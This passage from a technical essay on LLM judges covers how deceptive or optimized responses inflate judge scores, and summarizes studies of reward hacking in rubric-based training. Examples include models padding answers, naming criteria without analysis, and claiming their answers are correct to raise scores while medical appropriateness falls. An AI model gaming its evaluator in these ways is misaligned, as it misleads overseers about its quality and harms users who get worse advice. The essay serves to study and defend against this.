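The score conversion formulas use only the judge's score, so a deceptive essay and an honest one with the same score get the same converted score. Conversion can also increase the gain from deception. With the conversions fitted earlier to five essays, a trick that raises the judge's score by 1 point would raise the converted score by 1 point with the mean offset, 1.6 points with regression and 2 points with linear equating.

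Adding deceptive essays to the set used to fit the conversion does not solve this. If many of the essays that the judge scores highly in that set are deceptive, the formula will also lower the converted scores of honest essays with the same judge scores. Suspicious responses need to go to a detector or a person before conversion.

### Qualification on deceptive responses

ACTA shows that an ordinary qualification test does not ensure that a scoring program will reject deceptive answers. On real answers, the program's F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of correct answers the program accepts with the share of accepted answers that are correct. Before the extra training, the same program accepted 43.5% of the answers that mixed correct and incorrect diagnoses.

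Mixing a few deceptive responses into the usual test would not reveal much either. If 10 of 500 test responses are deceptive and the judge scores all 10 wrong, its overall agreement falls by only 2 percentage points. The deceptive responses need a separate result with its own pass mark.

They also need to be numerous. If a judge accepts none of n deceptive responses, the highest acceptance rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

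highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 26% for 10 responses and 3% for 100. The calculation assumes that the test responses resemble those the judge will score. A student may get only one attempt, but a system that generates many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one can find weaknesses in the judge that a fixed test set does not reveal.

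## Responses optimized against the judge's score

A response can get an inflated score even if nobody means to deceive the judge. Keeping the highest-scored of many responses favors both good responses and ones the judge overrates, and so does training a model on the judge's scores.

A common form of training compares several answers to each question and makes those with above-average scores more likely. If padding happens to raise scores, padded answers become more common, even if the model has no information about the judge.

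### The best of 100 responses

Suppose the quality of responses to a question follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same mean and standard deviation. This judge is neither severe nor lenient on average, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.71.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored response scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so that response's quality is only about half its score, or 1.77.

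| Responses generated | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Quality of the truly best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The selected response here is still much better than a random one, but the judge's score overstates the selected response's quality by more as the pool grows.

A mean offset fitted on ordinary responses does not correct this gap. The judge's average error on those responses is 0, so the offset is 0 and the winner's converted score stays at 3.55. Regression halves every score because each extra point of score corresponds, on average, to half a point of quality. It correctly predicts 1.77 for the winner, and this holds for larger pools as long as the responses come from the same source.

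Averaging five judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduces the overstatement for the highest-scoring of 100 responses from 1.77 to 1.19, and even an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it only to about 1.02. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all the judges overrate a response by one point, their scores are the same as if the response were one point better and they shared no error. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

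Real judges can be much worse at picking the best answer than their overall agreement with reference scores suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the dataset's reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have given.

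The overall correlation was higher because some questions got better answers from every model, which doesn't help the judge choose between answers to the same question. The judge also gave the same score to both answers in about two-thirds of the pairs it had to choose between. In a separate test with two answers per question, asking the judge which was better raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. A qualification test for best-of-N selection should therefore measure how well the judge ranks answers to the same question.

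### When training changes the errors

Regression fails when training changes how the judge's errors relate to quality. Suppose a model learns to write longer answers, which lowers their average quality from 0 to −0.5 but raises the judge's average error from 0 to 2.5. The average score rises to 2, and a regression fitted before training converts this to an estimated quality of 1, even though the answers have become worse.

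*Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias raises or lowers all of a judge's scores equally but cannot make true quality fall while the score rises. For that to happen, the bias has to grow. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true reward, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimization that acts on the bias while true reward stays flat or falls.

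Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, show that a conversion from judge scores to reference scores can fail on a new source of responses. They fitted the conversion on one model's answers and applied it to four other models. It worked for a near-copy of the original, a larger model and a model with a different prompt. For the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful model, the reference scores averaged 0.31 below the converted scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not human raters. Nobody had optimized the unhelpful model against the judge, so the result is evidence about changed responses in general, not about training.

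### Reward over-optimization

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as optimization against a reward model continues. Reward models learn from pairwise preferences to predict which answer people will like better. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so one large reward model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers instead. The researchers used these labels to train and test smaller "proxy" models.

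When the researchers optimized answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising. The large model's "gold" score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

- **Best-of-n selection:** R = d × (α − β × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score. The distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for the best of 100. α reflects how fast quality improves at first. β reflects how strongly over-optimization reduces the gains, and it was smaller for larger proxies. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β.

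Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Independent errors like those in the best-of-100 example cannot explain the fall, because with such errors the winner's quality rises more slowly than its score but never declines.

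In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later worked out a law that also includes the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments. They also used a large model in place of people, so both sets of curves describe divergence from a better model, not directly from human judgment.

### Why qualification cannot guarantee accuracy

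The argument that a qualification test cannot guarantee accuracy under optimization has four premises:

1. A qualification test estimates the judge's errors on responses like those in the test.
2. The judge makes some errors.
3. Optimization favors responses that the judge overrates, so they are more common among optimized responses than in the test.
4. Training can also produce kinds of response that the test did not contain.

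It follows that a judge can pass the test and still be badly wrong about optimized responses.

The first premise is true of any test based on a sample. The second holds for essays and open-ended advice, but not for some other tasks, such as arithmetic problems that a program can check exactly.

The third premise matters most when a flaw is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a phrase that always earns the top score. A test of 100 responses has only a 1% chance of including one. Each training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study of medical advice, produced 153,600 answers (300 steps, 64 questions per step, eight answers per question). The phrase would appear about 15 times in a run of that size, even if training didn't make it more common.

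The fourth premise depends on how far training changes the model's answers. A judge can stay accurate throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) had a judge estimate the probability that each answer was correct, and checked 25,600 answers per training run against an answer key the judge had not seen. The judge's probabilities differed from actual accuracy by about 0.07 on average, half as much as those of a more conventional judge, and this difference did not grow during training. The tasks had definite answers, which makes them easier to judge than essays.

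Qualification therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will score optimized responses accurately, though it may still do so. A developer who uses the judge to pick the best of 100 responses can largely address this risk by testing the judge on responses picked that way. During training, such a test goes out of date as the model changes.

### Training on rubric scores

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores from GPT-4o-mini. Each question had its own rubric, usually a list of 7 to 20 criteria written by another model. The table shows the results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

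| What the judge used to score answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A scale from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same scale and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models, so some of these gains could come from answers that exploit its mistakes. On GPQA-Diamond, rubric training beat training on plain 1–10 ratings by up to 7% in relative terms. This is better evidence because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test that needs no judgment of quality. Neither result shows whether the judge's scores diverged from human scores during training.

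Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such a divergence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but all three panel models rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

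| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training: medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training: science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits the panel rejected: medicine | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected: science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise for GPT-4o-mini may not come from exploitation. A judge that makes random mistakes will keep giving some false credits, and these become a larger share of new credits as real improvement slows. But other evidence also points to exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's leveled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

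A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something in the answer, and only 9% was for accuracy or things to avoid.

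### Detailed rubrics and exemplars

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether the way a judge combines detailed criteria affects the divergence. Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised a model's coverage, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria. But it halved the model's appropriateness, its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an urgent referral is clear. The model never trained on this second set. The researchers then changed how the judge combined the training criteria.

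| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When a score simply adds up the criteria, a model can make up for missing the key decision by earning easy points. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Shortening answers hardly helped, but changing how the score combined the criteria recovered about a third of the loss.

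The rewritten groups also slowed the decline. In a second set of runs, appropriateness under the simple sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With the rewritten groups, it was still 50.3 at step 50 but ended at 35.3. The physicians supplied the criteria, but another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures.

Dropping unreliable criteria can help too. *RAR^2* (2026) had the judge repeat each verdict and removed criteria on which random variation outweighed the differences between answers. Unstable criteria made up more than 40% of the training signal on HealthBench. Removing unreliable ones raised average benchmark scores by 3.1 points for a small model and 3.7 for a larger one. But this filter cannot catch an error that the judge makes every time. Making the judge less random made its verdicts more stable but reduced its agreement with experts by more than 15%.

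The most favorable result with human evaluators comes from essay feedback. In *Beyond Score Prediction*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score student essays and comment on them. The reward for scoring came from human scores, and the reward for comments came from an AI judge with 166 yes/no criteria. On 240 essays, people preferred the trained model's comments to those of the original model and of a model trained only on scoring.

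The training program also skipped the comment reward on most steps once the average was high enough, which may have limited over-optimization. The human comparison covers only the finished model, so it cannot show whether the judge's scores and human preferences diverged during training. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), which trained on expert rubrics, also found no systematic loss of quality when researchers inspected a sample of answers from before and after training.

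None of these experiments trained the same model with and without human-scored exemplars in the judge's prompt, so it is unknown whether exemplars delay the divergence. Judging by the best-of-100 example, exemplars that only correct the judge's severity would not change which response wins or affect training that compares answers to the same question. If exemplars halved the standard deviation of the judge's errors in that example, the winner's score would overstate its quality by 0.56 instead of 1.77. This large improvement would not stop the model from learning to exploit new judge errors during training.

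### Fresh human scores and renewed exemplars

The most direct remedy is to have people score optimized responses without seeing the judge's scores. A small sample is enough if the gap is large. In the best-of-100 example, if the human scores are accurate, the average error estimated from 25 winners would have a standard error of about 0.15, so a gap of 1.77 would be obvious. Landesberg and Narayan recommend a similar check on a small sample from every new model. If the average difference between converted and reference scores is not close to zero, the developer should refit the conversion or stop reporting absolute scores.

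The sample should include high-scoring responses, since those influence training the most. The developer can use some of the newly scored responses to refit the conversion and add others to the prompt as exemplars, with reasons for their scores. For example, a long answer that hides its main advice could show the judge a response that looks like a 5 but should score a 2. The developer should also keep the original exemplars, so that the standard does not drift, and set aside some new responses for the next test.

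The new scores have to come from outside the judge. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) studied an image generator that learned from its own ratings. As training changed the images, the rank correlation between a fixed copy of the judge and a panel of outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan then retrained the judge five times on its own labels for new images. Agreement recovered a little each time, but successive peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19.

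Training worked much better when it combined the outside panel's scores for one image in 16 with a locked copy of the judge and a more demanding version of its reward. On two benchmarks, the resulting model did better than one trained on outside scores for every image. Although the panel consisted of AI models trained on human preferences rather than human raters, the result suggests that a small number of independent scores can help a lot.

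Gao and colleagues estimate that, in reinforcement learning, spreading the same amount of training over k rounds of renewal, with fresh labels collected in each, raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Renewal also does not remove the overstatement that comes from selecting on random error.

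Fresh scores can also expose faults in the judge's instructions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores learned to raise its scores by claiming its answers were correct. Scores fell when a judge regraded suspicious answers and had to quote the text supporting each verdict. Developers can look for some of these faults before training by editing ordinary answers and rescoring them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, similar to the change of about 1 point from a harmless paraphrase.

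### Limits on optimization

A developer can also optimize less. Choosing from 10 responses instead of 100 reduces the overstatement from 1.77 to 1.09, but it also lowers the chosen response's quality by the same 0.68 points. Optimizing less improves quality only when further optimization would make responses worse.

A developer cannot detect that point from the judge's own score. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores were highest at or near the end of training, although the panel's had peaked much earlier. The researchers also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers became without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's peak, so it could help a developer decide when to pay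 for human scores.

Another common limit is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behavior. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and did not produce better answers at a given distance from the original model. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness left coverage close to that of the untrained model.
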